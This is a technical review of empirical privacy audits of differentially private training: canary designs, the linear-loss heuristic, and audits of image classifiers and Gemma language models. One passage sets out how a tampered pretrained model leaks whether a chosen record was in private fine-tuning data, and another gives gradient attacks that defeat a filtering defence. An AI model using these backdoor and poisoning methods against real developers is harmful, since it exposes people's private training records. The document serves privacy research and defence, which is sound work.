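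The exception for small batches has limited use. In the one-parameter experiment, a batch of twice σ was already enough to preserve the signal, and private training normally uses batches of hundreds or thousands with a σ of around 1 to 5, so B/σ is far above that level. A better reason to expect some protection in practice is that both constructions require the gradients of every other record in the batch to point in whatever direction preserves the canary's signal, and genuine gradients rarely do. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses, such as cross-entropy in a network with ReLU activations, can preserve as much of the signal.

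### The linear-loss heuristic

If most networks behave more like the additive model than like these constructions, it may be more informative to calculate the leakage under that model and compare it with audits. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, a separate paper from their work on one-run audits, do this by assuming that every loss is linear. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so the canary cannot affect the other gradients and the final model is just a sum. With C = 1, an auditor of the final model has to distinguish

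P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from Q = N(0, σ²T).

The binomial term counts how many batches contained the canary. The heuristic ε is the smallest value for which these two distributions satisfy DP in both directions at the chosen δ. It is an exact guarantee for linear losses and an estimate for other losses. The canary appears about once every 1/q steps, so 1/q corresponds to k in the additive model. When q = 1, the formula reduces to μ = √T/σ, as in the audits that insert the canary at every step.

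Steinke and colleagues first tested the heuristic with a crafted gradient in a dataset whose other gradients were all zero, using 100,000 runs with the crafted gradient and 100,000 without it. The empirical ε came close to the heuristic except when there were few steps. This setup satisfies the heuristic's assumptions by design, so the result mainly confirms the calculation. When real CIFAR-10 images filled the other batch positions, the same kind of attack gave an empirical ε far below the heuristic, and planted images gave higher values than crafted gradients.

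They also audited image classifiers and versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model, that they had fine-tuned on conversations. For the language models, the canaries were tokens that never appeared in those conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Theoretical ε | Heuristic ε | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
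| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, conversations | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, conversations | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, conversations | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The heuristic is nearly constant because Steinke and colleagues chose the noise to keep it that way. In their experiment, the empirical ε also stayed flat, while the theoretical ε for Gemma 2 more than tripled. Accuracy and language-model quality barely changed. They take this as a challenge to the usual advice to train privately with very large batches, since much of the apparent disadvantage of small batches may come from assuming that the attacker sees every model. But a weak attack could also give a flat result, and the heuristic is about three to four times as high as the measured values. It is more useful as an upper limit on the attacks they tried than as a prediction of audit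 results.

The heuristic is also not a true upper bound. Steinke and colleagues give several counterexamples, some of them mild. In one, a quadratic regulariser (a penalty on large weights) halves the weight at each step, which removes slightly more of the old noise than of the canary's signal. With three steps, σ = 1 and q = 0.1, the true ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 2.274, compared with 2.222 for the linear loss. In the settings they tested, the true ε with such regularisers exceeded the heuristic by at most 3% when they used the heuristic's highest value over runs of the same length or shorter.

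The severe counterexamples store the history of training in the weights, much as Annamalai's loss function does. One uses an artificial regulariser that moves each weight's value into the next position at every step, so the final model contains a noisy record of the whole run. Another uses no regulariser and has one model parameter for each training step. If the canary is in the batch at step i, it adds 1 to parameter i. The gradients of the other records then push that parameter to a large positive or negative value, depending on which side of a threshold it falls, and keep resetting it so that later noise can't obscure it. In 100,000 runs, this attack reached the full theoretical ε from the final model alone. Like the other constructions, it needs batches large enough for the combined gradients to overpower the noise.

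Steinke and colleagues suggest using the heuristic to compare settings before training, though not as a replacement for a proof. They also suggest it as a target for researchers, who should try to find attacks on realistic networks that exceed it and prove upper bounds as low as it.

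## How much leakage do audits find with real examples and only the final model?

These audits usually find an empirical ε of 2 or less when the theoretical ε is 8. They come much closer to the theoretical value when the auditor also chooses the initial weights and every training step uses the canary.

### Detecting a canary by its loss

In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it. They scored each finished model by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the canary's label. A high score suggests the model has learned the canary.

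At a theoretical ε of 8, this audit gave an empirical ε of about 1.6 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using Bayesian intervals. The empirical ε was much lower for a smaller convolutional network and for the Purchase data, and the audit detected no leakage on the dataset of random pixels and labels. Nasr and colleagues point out that the Wide ResNet was more than 70% accurate, while the smaller network and the Purchase model were below 50%. Noise that keeps a model from learning its task probably also keeps it from learning a single unusual example.

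Without noise, the same test works almost perfectly. When Nasr and colleagues clipped the gradients but added no noise, the lower bound was 23.4 at a clipping norm of 0.1, 26.8 at 1 and 41.0 at 10. The highest possible bound with 2,000 models was 44.0. The loss therefore reveals a memorised canary, but noise makes the test harder because the signal from an input canary is weak by comparison.

A rough calculation shows where the signal goes. Suppose that the canary enters every batch and has no effect on the other gradients. Let h be the gradient of the canary's loss at the final model. For small changes, the canary lowers its own final loss in proportion to how far its past gradients point along h, while the accumulated noise along h blurs the result. Dividing the shift by the blur gives

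μ ≈ (√T/σ) · average of rₜ cos φₜ,

where rₜ is the length of the canary's clipped gradient at step t as a fraction of C, and φₜ is the angle between that gradient and h. A crafted gradient that always has length C and never turns, scored along its own direction, reaches the full √T/σ. In the earlier example with σ = 10 and 100 steps, a canary whose gradient has half the permitted length and lies 60 degrees away from h has a μ of 0.25 instead of 1. Its ε is about 0.9 instead of 4.4.

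Both factors tend to be low for real examples. The gradient shrinks as the model learns the canary, so an effective canary has less influence on later steps. The gradient's direction depends on the current weights, which change at every step, so an early update may have little effect on the final loss. The formula also leaves out other sources of variation in the canary's loss between runs, such as random starting weights, the choice of batches and the noise's effect on the other records' gradients. These spread out the scores whether or not the canary was present.

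However, planted images did better than crafted gradients in the CIFAR-10 audits of *The Last Iterate Advantage*, for which Steinke and colleagues trained 512 models with each canary and 512 without it. They explain that the gradient attacks they borrowed rely on intermediate models, while an attack that checks the loss does not. The gradient attacks may also have done worse because Steinke and colleagues scored them by the dot product of the canary with the final weights, whereas Cebere and colleagues used the change in weights since the start of training. If the starting weights varied between runs, that variation would have added noise to Steinke and colleagues' score.

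### Mislabelled images, blank images and ClipBKD

An ordinary image with its correct label makes a poor canary, because a good model predicts that label whether or not it was trained on the image. A wrong label and a blank image both avoid this problem, the latter because the model learns little from the other photographs about how to label it. Of the canaries Nasr and colleagues tried, these two had the losses that were easiest to tell apart between models trained with and without the canary.

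Jagielski and colleagues designed a canary specifically to withstand clipping. They began with logistic regression, where the gradient for an example x is

∇ℓ = ℓ′ · x,

with ℓ′ measuring how steeply the loss changes with the model's output. Earlier data-poisoning attacks tried to make ℓ′ large, so that a few planted examples would move the model a long way. Clipping cancels this advantage. One standard attack puts a white square in the corner of some images and changes their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, it gave an ε of at most 0.11 when training clipped the gradients, even with no noise.

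Their alternative, ClipBKD, relies on the direction of the gradient instead of its length:

1. Use a singular value decomposition of the dataset to find the direction in which its examples vary least.
2. Create an example that lies along this direction and is about as long as the other examples.
3. Give it the label that a previously trained model considers least likely.
4. Put one, two, four or eight copies into the training set, and divide the resulting ε by the number of copies.

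In logistic regression, the canary's gradient points along the canary itself. The other records vary little in that direction, so their gradients also vary little there, which makes the canary's modest effect on the model easier to detect. To score a model, the auditor compares its output on the canary with its output on an input of zeros.

For a two-layer network trained to tell T-shirts from trousers, the best result at a theoretical ε of 8 was 1.90. Jagielski and colleagues chose the detection threshold on a separate set of 1,000 models, so that step did not inflate the figure, but they reported only the best result across four numbers of copies. On the Purchase data at a theoretical ε of 4, ClipBKD gave 0.46 and an ordinary membership inference attack gave 0.04.

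The result of 1.90 depended on starting every model from the same weights. With the usual random starting weights, it fell to 0.53. At a clipping norm of 0.5 instead of 2, the same change lowered the result from 1.61 to 0.07. Random weights hid the canary even when training added no noise. Without noise, the auditor guessed right every time from fixed weights and got 4.54, the maximum for 500 models on each side. From random weights, the result was between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on the clipping norm. The effect was smaller on the Purchase data, where longer training at a higher learning rate left less trace of the starting weights. An outsider who does not know the starting weights can therefore be at a real disadvantage, which the theoretical ε does not account for.

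*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022), by Lu and colleagues, reports that a canary made by adversarial perturbation (small changes chosen to mislead a classifier) performs about as well as ClipBKD on DP-SGD.

### Choosing the starting weights

If a canary is easier to detect when the starting weights are fixed than when they are random, choosing the weights carefully might make it easier still. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested this in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, using a blank image as the canary and its loss on the final model as the score. They looked for starting weights that give the ordinary records small gradients, so that the canary's gradient stands out.

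They got such weights by training without privacy. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network on half of the dataset for five epochs and then used DP-SGD on the other 30,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they trained first on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and then on half of CIFAR-10, which left 25,000 images for private training. For comparison, they drew one set of random weights and used it for every model.

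Each audit used 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and the table shows averages over five repetitions. The last column gives the calculated result that a perfect attack would typically establish with the same number of models, assuming that the scores are exactly Gaussian, δ is 10⁻⁵ and the auditor fixes the threshold in advance, halfway between the two centres.

| Theoretical ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start | Perfect attack with 200 models |
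|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.3 |

At ε = 10, pretraining raised the empirical ε on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 4.96. On MNIST, the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51 over the five epochs of pretraining, while the empirical ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

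As the last column shows, even a perfect attack could hardly prove an ε much above 6.48 with so few models, so falling short of 10 doesn't by itself mean the attack was weak. The comparison slightly favors the real audits, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro picked the best threshold on the same scores they used to count errors. Allowing for that, the MNIST audit still seems to have captured most of the leakage, while the CIFAR-10 audit probably missed some. We can learn almost nothing about the attack from the values near zero at ε = 1 and 2, because 200 models are too few to detect leakage that small.

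Smaller datasets gave higher results at ε = 10. With 1,000 records, the empirical ε was 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10, and with 100 records it was 7.41 and 7.01. Annamalai and De Cristofaro adjusted the learning rate so that each record, including the canary, had the same influence at every dataset size, but in a smaller dataset fewer other gradients interfered with the canary's. Raising the clipping norm C to 10 made the audits looser, as expected when the noise grows with C and the canary's gradient does not.

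### Why the auditor may choose the initialisation

The privacy proof holds for any starting weights, because clipping and noise limit the leakage of each step whatever the model's current weights. The theoretical ε therefore covers even the worst starting point, and leakage that appears only from unusual starting weights still counts against the guarantee. The starting weights must be the same whether or not the canary is in the dataset, since otherwise they could reveal its presence before private training began. Annamalai and De Cristofaro met this condition by pretraining on separate data.

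The assumption is also fairly realistic, because developers often fine-tune a public model on private data, and anyone can get that model's starting weights. Whoever publishes the model could even choose the weights to aid an attack. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite Feng and Tramèr, who achieved tight audits with poisoned pretrained models when training only the last layer.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro use "worst-case initial parameters" to mean the weights of a model that was already good at the task. They did not search for the most revealing weights, so a determined attacker might find weights that leak more. But their pretraining data came from the same dataset as the private data. Few developers have that much public data so similar to their private records, and those who do have less need to train on the private records.

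A more important departure from practice is that every training step used the whole dataset. The canary therefore took part in every update, as it did in the tight audits by Cebere and colleagues. The results do not show what happens when a record enters only a few batches, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave that question open for realistic losses and datasets.

The audits came closest to the theoretical ε when only the last layer of a network was trained. The other layers then compute fixed features of each image, so training amounts to logistic regression, for which ClipBKD was designed. Each audit used ClipBKD and 1,000 models, with a large Wide ResNet pretrained on small ImageNet images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. At a theoretical ε of 10, the results section gives an empirical ε of 9.33 when the last layer started from pretrained weights and 9.19 when it started from random ones.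 The introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for what appears to be the same comparison. On either set of figures, a real input and the final model were enough for a fairly tight audit, and the starting weights mattered much less than they did for whole networks.

### Optimising canaries through training

Boglioni and colleagues left the starting weights alone and improved the images. Their method computes a metagradient, which measures how the outcome of an entire training run would change if something fixed beforehand, here the pixels of the canaries, were slightly different. It works as follows:

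1. Pick 1,000 images at random from the dataset as the initial canaries.
2. Split them randomly into two halves, add one half to the training data, and train a small network, ResNet-9, without DP.
3. Subtract the total loss on the excluded canaries from the total loss on the included ones. The auditor wants this number to be as low as possible, which means that the network has learned the canaries it saw and cannot predict the labels of those it did not see.
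4. Work backwards through the whole training run to find how each pixel affects that number, and adjust the pixels to lower it.
5. Repeat this 500 times, each time with a new split, new starting weights and a new order of the data.

Step 4 would normally need far too much memory, so Boglioni and colleagues use REPLAY, a method by Engstrom and colleagues that reduces the memory to a manageable amount. Optimising a set of canaries takes 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU, but an auditor can reuse the set for other networks and privacy levels. The optimised canaries look to a person like random shapes and patterns.

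Boglioni and colleagues added 500 of the 1,000 canaries to 49,000 ordinary images and trained a Wide ResNet once with DP-SGD. They paired each included canary with an excluded one. For the pairs with the largest differences in loss, they guessed that the canary with the lower loss had been in the training data. They converted the number of correct guesses into ε with the one-run method of Mahloujifar and colleagues. The table gives their averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8. In the fine-tuning experiments, they first trained the network on public ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.

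| Canaries | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 0.405 | 0.687 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.225 | 0.632 |
| ClipBKD, adapted to 1,000 canaries | 0.270 | 0.841 |
| Metagradient | 0.732 | 1.207 |
| Largest gradient norm | 0.970 | 1.793 |

Optimising the canaries nearly doubled the measured leakage for random images and more than tripled it for mislabelled ones. Canaries optimised on a small network trained without privacy also improved the audit of a larger one trained with it, so the auditor does not need to know the exact model in advance. Every kind of canary did better after public pretraining, which is consistent with Annamalai and De Cristofaro's finding that a good starting point makes canaries stand out.

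The last row comes from a much simpler method that a peer reviewer suggested. It changes the pixels of 1,000 test images to maximize the length of the loss gradient on a ResNet-9 trained without privacy. This addresses the problem of gradients shorter than C, but not the problem of direction.

The simpler method did better on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. It did about as well on CIFAR-100 and worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the gap after fine-tuning was 0.227 to 1.483. It also did worse on CIFAR-10 when Boglioni and colleagues replaced the Wide ResNet with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. There, after fine-tuning, the metagradient canaries gave 1.742 and the simpler ones only 0.205, so images that produce long gradients in one kind of network may not do so in another. The filtering defence by Modi and colleagues also targets conspicuous examples like these.

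The low numbers in the ClipBKD row may be weak evidence about ClipBKD as it was originally designed. Boglioni and colleagues say that the method uses the dataset's top principal component, so they took the top 1,000 to get enough canaries. But Jagielski and colleagues chose the direction of least variance, which is the last component. If the code follows the description, the experiment tested nearly the reverse of the original design.

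Small differences between canaries mean little in these experiments. Boglioni and colleagues tried many different numbers of guesses and reported the one that gave the highest ε, which can produce an ε above zero even for uninformative canaries. When they used the one-run conversion of Steinke and colleagues instead, random MNIST images gave an empirical ε of 0.212 at a theoretical ε of 8 and 0.217 at a theoretical ε of 1. These estimates probably don't measure leakage, since they barely changed when the privacy guarantee became much stronger. Optimised canaries have a convincingly large advantage at a theoretical ε of 8, but at 1 the rankings are close to random. Using a single training run also limits how much leakage an audit can demonstrate with any canary.

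### Canaries for language models

Text is harder to optimise than images because an auditor can't change a word by a small amount in the direction of a gradient. Most designs for language models instead look for text that is unusual enough to stand out. Steinke and colleagues did this with the unused tokens in their Gemma 2 audit, but left the search for better canaries to others. (Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model processes.)

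Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, rebuilt two later designs to compare with their own. Panda and colleagues (2025) take two tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never next to each other, and repeat the pair to fill the canary. Meeus and colleagues (2025) combine the opening of a real record with a continuation to which a model assigns a moderately low probability. They designed these canaries for cases where the developer releases only text generated by the model. A canary that is too strange may never influence that text, so a familiar opening helps.

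Mitchell and colleagues make canaries by asking a language model to write a plausible example of the private data and sampling its answer at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. For a model fine-tuned on the Enron emails, a public archive from the energy company, they asked for an internal company email from around 2000. At a temperature of 0.8 the result reads like office correspondence, while at 3 it looks almost like random tokens. The auditor can make these canaries without seeing any private records, but must know what kind of text the records contain.

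Their main experiments fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, without DP. They planted 3,000 canaries and kept another 3,000 out as a control. The score is

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | original model).

Subtracting the second term corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. To compute that term, the auditor needs the original model, much as Cebere and colleagues needed the initial weights.

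The high-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect. Those made entirely of random tokens were the most unusual, but they were harder to detect unless the auditor repeated each one 30 times. This seems to be because Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method with limited capacity that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In a smaller Gemma model, the best temperature rose with the size of those matrices, from at most 1 for the smallest to 2 for the largest. When they trained all the weights, the model memorised even the random tokens.

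They also tested DP-SGD, but with so little noise that the guarantee offered almost no protection. The noise multiplier σ was about 0.004, and the theoretical μ was around 13,000 if each canary entered every batch, or 572 if it entered five. Each canary appeared once in the training data. Only the high-temperature canaries produced an estimated μ above 1.35, the level that Mitchell and colleagues treat as concerning, which corresponds to detecting 75% of the canaries at a 25% false-alarm rate. An auditor using only the older designs could have mistaken this nearly unprotected training run for a reasonably private one.

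This experiment compares canaries and provides little evidence about what leaks at a theoretical ε of 8. Its μ is also an estimate, not a proven lower bound, because Mitchell and colleagues took the highest value over many thresholds and pooled thousands of canaries from one model.

The best canary can also depend on the attack. To audit a model when only its generated text is public, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 generated emails and scored the canaries with it. This attack detected far more leakage than an earlier one by Meeus and colleagues, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. The high-temperature canaries were again the strongest under the new attack, but the canaries of Meeus and colleagues did better under the older one. Even the new attack detected much less leakage from the generated emails than the auditor could from the fine-tuned model that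 produced them.

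## Could a real example produce the gradients that the strongest audits insert?

A real example can produce gradients close to the inserted ones if the starting weights suit it, and an attacker can prepare weights that do. This is much harder with ordinary starting weights, mainly because the size of an example's gradient changes as the model learns.

The tight hidden-state audits by Cebere and colleagues matter to someone whose record is a photo only if some photo could produce the gradients they inserted. The audits measure how much a worst-case sequence of gradients reveals, and they deliberately leave aside "craftability", meaning whether anyone could construct an example that yields the sequence. Cebere and colleagues think some example probably could yield it, because the loss of a neural network is non-convex, but they don't prove it. Their conclusion about the accounting holds whether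 or not such an example exists.

### What the example would have to do

To match the inserted gradient, a real example needs a gradient that has norm at least C at every step (clipping removes any excess) and always points in the same direction. The other records must also contribute little in that direction. The direction can span many parameters. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers a gradient of ±C/√n in each of n known parameters. If an attacker multiplies each parameter's change by the sign of its gradient, adds the results and divides by √n, the example produces a shift of size C in noise of standard deviation σC, exactly as with one parameter.

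Real examples do not reliably produce gradients of the required length. Gradient length varied over training and between architectures in the 30 runs that Cebere and colleagues tracked. A hidden-state auditor cannot match the clipping norm to the canary's gradient because the auditor never observes that gradient.

The last layer of a classifier is the easiest place to see the cause. For the weight that connects feature k to class j, the gradient is

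h_k · (s_j − y_j),

where h_k is the value of the feature, s_j is the probability the model gives to class j, and y_j is 1 for the example's label and 0 for the other classes. The second factor is the model's error, and it shrinks as the model learns the example. Suppose the features have length 10 and all the error is between two classes. An error of 0.9 gives a gradient of length 12.7, which clipping at C = 1 reduces to full strength. Once the error has fallen to 0.01, the length is only 0.14.

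Existing methods for crafting inputs don't solve this. Nasr and colleagues fit an image to the model's current weights, which a hidden-state auditor does not have. Pradhan and colleagues adjust a blank image until its gradient points away from that of a chosen record, but they use only the final weights of one reference model. Their printed objective also penalises any difference between the two gradients, so its two terms partly conflict. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) refines canary images during training, but its exact formula and convergence guarantee require a strongly convex loss.

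### Weights prepared for one example

The attacker in Feng and Tramèr's paper publishes a tampered pretrained model and waits for someone to fine-tune it on private data. The attacker has a target in mind, such as one particular photo, and wants to know whether the private data includes it. If the victim trains only the last layer, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sets the earlier layers so that one feature, h₁, is very large for the target and zero for every other input. The victim keeps these layers frozen.
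2. When the target enters a batch, h₁ dominates its gradient, so nearly all of the clipped gradient falls on the weights that connect h₁ to the classes. No other record's gradient changes these weights.
3. Because h₁ is so large, the model is almost certain of one class, and the attacker arranges for that class to be wrong. The errors are then about +1 for the wrong class and −1 for the right one, which gives a clipped gradient of +C/√2 and −C/√2 in two fixed weights.
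4. After training, the attacker queries the model on the target and compares the outputs with those of the original model. Dividing the difference by a known multiple of h₁ reveals how far the two weights moved.

The third step keeps the error from shrinking. Training changes the two weights too little to correct the prediction, so the gradient keeps its length and direction. A second version of the attack lets the victim train three layers and concentrates the gradient on a single bias.

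Feng and Tramèr tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network pretrained on CIFAR-100. They estimate that at least 97% of the gradient's length fell on the intended weights. They calculated the lower bound from the distributions of the attacker's score with and without the target, rather than by training many models and counting errors. The table converts their ratios into values of ε, assuming that the gradient is fully concentrated.

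| Layers trained | Epochs | Theoretical ε | Calculated lower bound | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Last layer | 27 | 3 | 2.2 | 42% |
| Last layer | 69 | 5 | 3.6 | 43% |
| Last layer | 156 | 8 | 5.8 | 42% |
| Last three layers | 27 | 3 | 2.2 | 52% |

The linear-loss heuristic compares the same two distributions, so the shortfall of roughly 28% comes mostly from the noise of steps without the target and hardly at all from the example. At a theoretical ε of 8, the bound of 5.8 is far above the 2 or less that final-model audits with real examples usually find. But the bound is a calculation, and its accuracy depends on the prepared weights behaving as intended throughout training.

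The attacker needs a lot of control and must know the target exactly, and the victim must choose the tampered model and freeze most of it. The attack is most reliable if the attacker also sets the starting weights of the last layer. Victims often draw these weights at random, and the target's predicted class may then switch during training, which moves the gradient to other weights. This risk may not be negligible, although Feng and Tramèr ignore it after a rough calculation. In their setting for ε = 3, the noise moves each weight by about 0.02 over the whole run, while the two largest of ten weights drawn by Xavier initialisation for a layer with 64 inputs typically differ by only about 0.05.

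Even so, DP permits the attack, because its guarantee must hold for any starting weights. Feng and Tramèr conclude that a tighter guarantee against attackers who see only the final model must include assumptions that rule out such weights. Cebere and colleagues cite the attack as a case where a planted example could replace their inserted gradient. They doubt that the same example could also steer the gradients of other records, as their constructed error surface did to preserve the trace of a canary used only once.

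### Dropping the examples that stand out

An example with a large, unusual gradient is also easy for the trainer to spot. Modi and colleagues base a defence on this. The training code scores each record when it enters a batch, in most of their experiments by the largest coordinate of its gradient. After each epoch, the code drops the highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. Ranking within classes protects classes whose gradients are generally large.

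In the main experiments, the filter drops five images per class after each of 100 epochs, which removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

The theoretical ε stays the same, because dropping the highest-scoring records from two neighbouring datasets leaves two neighbouring datasets. Suppose a class has four records with scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, the canary scores 8, and the filter drops two records. Without the canary, it drops 9 and 7 and keeps 4 and 2. With the canary, it drops 9 and 8 and keeps 7, 4 and 2. The remaining datasets still differ by one record, but that record is the one with score 7 instead of the canary.

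This works only if each score depends solely on the record and the privately trained model. If the score measured distance from the dataset's average gradient, adding the canary would change every score, and the two runs could drop quite different records. The result of training must also not depend on the order of the records, since the two runs may drop records from different positions.

The rest of the proof follows ordinary composition. Once the first step has produced a noisy model, both runs filter their data by the same rule, so their datasets are still neighbouring. The guarantee for the next step therefore applies, and the leakage adds up as before. It doesn't shrink, because the two runs can still differ by a record at every step.

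This proof may not cover the algorithm as printed. It assumes the filter depends only on the data and the earlier models, but the algorithm updates a record's score only when a batch includes that record, so the scores also depend on the secret choice of batches. Scoring every record with the current model just before each removal would avoid the problem.

### Audits with and without the filter

Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with each canary and 200 without it, at a theoretical ε of 10. They calculated their main figures with the Gaussian formula and did not set aside models for choosing the threshold, so these figures may be too high. The last column gives the results of the unfiltered audits when half of the models were used only to choose the threshold.

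| Canary | Dataset | No filter | With filter | No filter, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 | 1.58 |
| ClipBKD | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial image | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| ClipBKD | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Adversarial image | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

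With the filter and a separate threshold, the result was zero in all seven cases, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each. Accuracy fell more on the Purchase data, from 87.7% to 83.1% at ε = 10.

Only the reductions on MNIST and for ClipBKD on CIFAR-10 are large enough to take seriously. Three experiments with a blank image on CIFAR-10, apparently with identical settings, gave 0, 0.36 and 0.43 with the filter, while the same canary gave 0.46 without it. When a quarter of the models were used to choose the threshold, the result for mislabelled MNIST images even reversed, rising from 0.70 without the filter to 0.83 with it.

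The filter also withstood the label-only attack that had broken the HAMP defence. In training without DP, the attack detected only 0.95% of the mislabelled images at the same false positive rate as before, apparently because the filter removes many of these images before the model memorises them.

### Trying to get past the filter

Modi and colleagues then tried to optimise an MNIST image that would leave a trace without being dropped. They trained a model with the filter, noted when it dropped the image, adjusted the pixels to lower the image's score at that point, and repeated this 50 times. The filter dropped the first version after about six epochs. The best version lasted about 17 epochs out of 100, but it was less revealing. Its empirical ε without the filter was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image, and its empirical ε with the filter was zero.

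The two aims conflict, since the image needs a large gradient to leave a trace and a small one to avoid removal. However, the search was fairly weak. Modi and colleagues estimated how detectable an image would be from the loss under the initial weights, because they considered it intractable to differentiate through all of training. Boglioni and colleagues differentiated through entire training runs, though without DP, and the same approach might find images that stay just below the cut-off.

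Modi and colleagues broke the filter by inserting gradients instead of images. They inserted 500 copies of a gradient of size 1 and 600 copies of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. Each group sums to a gradient of size 500, so the two cancel. The filter drops the larger gradients first, which leaves the smaller ones unopposed. On MNIST, the empirical ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it, though the paper's prose describes the first figure as near zero. The Gaussian formula returns 27.26 when the attacker classifies all 400 models correctly, so that is the most this audit could report.

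The two datasets differ by 1,100 records, so these figures don't contradict a theoretical ε of 10. Pradhan and colleagues give the standard rule for groups: for k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes

δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group's δ is 0.22 for two records and in the thousands for three. Any mechanism satisfies a guarantee with δ above 1, so by this rule the guarantee gives no protection to groups of three or more. Dividing 27.26 by 1,100 also doesn't give a valid lower bound for one record, because the group's δ grows along with its ε.

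Modi and colleagues tried to reproduce the cancelling attack with real inputs. They used a single-layer network, where an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the input, so choosing the input also chooses the gradient's direction. They tried inputs with one very large entry, large random inputs, and inputs optimised to produce large gradients. The filter consistently dropped only about 1% of these canaries, too few to unbalance the two groups. The attack works only if one group's gradients stay slightly larger than the other's, but the errors change from epoch to epoch and the attacker cannot control them. Feng and Tramèr's attacker can control the errors because the prepared weights keep them near ±1.

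### Real protection or weak audits?

Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for their low figures. The filtered algorithm may leak less in the hidden-state, input-space setting, or current canaries may be too weak to reveal the leak.

Dropping a canary early should provide some real protection, because a canary dropped after six of 100 epochs makes only 6% of its usual contribution. If gradients simply add up, its μ in the final model falls by the same proportion. Starting from an ε of 10, where μ is about 2, that leaves an ε of about 0.4, so even a good audit should find a result near zero. An attacker who saw every step could ignore the later noise and would still get an ε of about 2.

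But the filter protects only the records it drops, and it does so by keeping the model from learning from them. Modi and colleagues tested the side effects on a version of MNIST in which most images of each class share a colour. When 0.5% of the images had the unusual colour, the filter removed all of them. When 25% had it, the filter removed 3 to 4% of them and about 1% of the rest. Without the filter, a canary with the unusual colour gave an empirical ε of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one with the common colour. The filter may therefore keep the model from learning from the people who most need protection from memorisation.

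Removing the most exposed records can also make others more exposed, which Carlini and colleagues called the privacy onion effect in 2022. Modi and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,000 MNIST models and found no other record whose loss was nearly as revealing as the canary's had been without the filter. But as they describe the experiment, the models differed only in whether the training data included the canary, so the test can show whether other records' losses reveal the canary's presence, but not whether those records had themselves become easier to detect.

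The audits may have been weak. Even without the filter, the highest figure in the table is 3.71 out of a possible 10, so the canaries may have missed much of the leakage. They were also designed to be conspicuous, which the filter penalises. When Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images at once, the filter caught about three quarters of them, but the empirical ε for the group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. With a separate threshold, it rose from 1.18 to 1.43.

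Modi and colleagues did not test the metagradient canaries of Boglioni and colleagues or a model with prepared weights. Testing prepared weights would be especially informative. The simplest form of Feng and Tramèr's attack produces a gradient of about 0.7C in each of two weights, so the filter would probably drop the target. An attacker who prepared many features could instead spread the gradient evenly over 10,000 weights. Its length would still be C, but its largest coordinate would be only C/100, which might be small enough to pass the filter.

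## Can results from different settings be compared?

Results from different settings are comparable only if the audits also share a statistical method, a definition of neighbouring datasets and a similar number of training runs. Any of these can change an empirical ε as much as a different threat model. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 MNIST models at a theoretical ε of 10, half of them with a blank image as the canary, and analysed the same models in eight ways, obtaining empirical ε values from 0.13 to 4.01.

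| Models that supplied the error counts | Direct formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the threshold chosen on the same models | 1.44 | 4.01 |
| 75%, with the threshold chosen on the rest | 1.16 | 2.87 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.31 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 1.86 |

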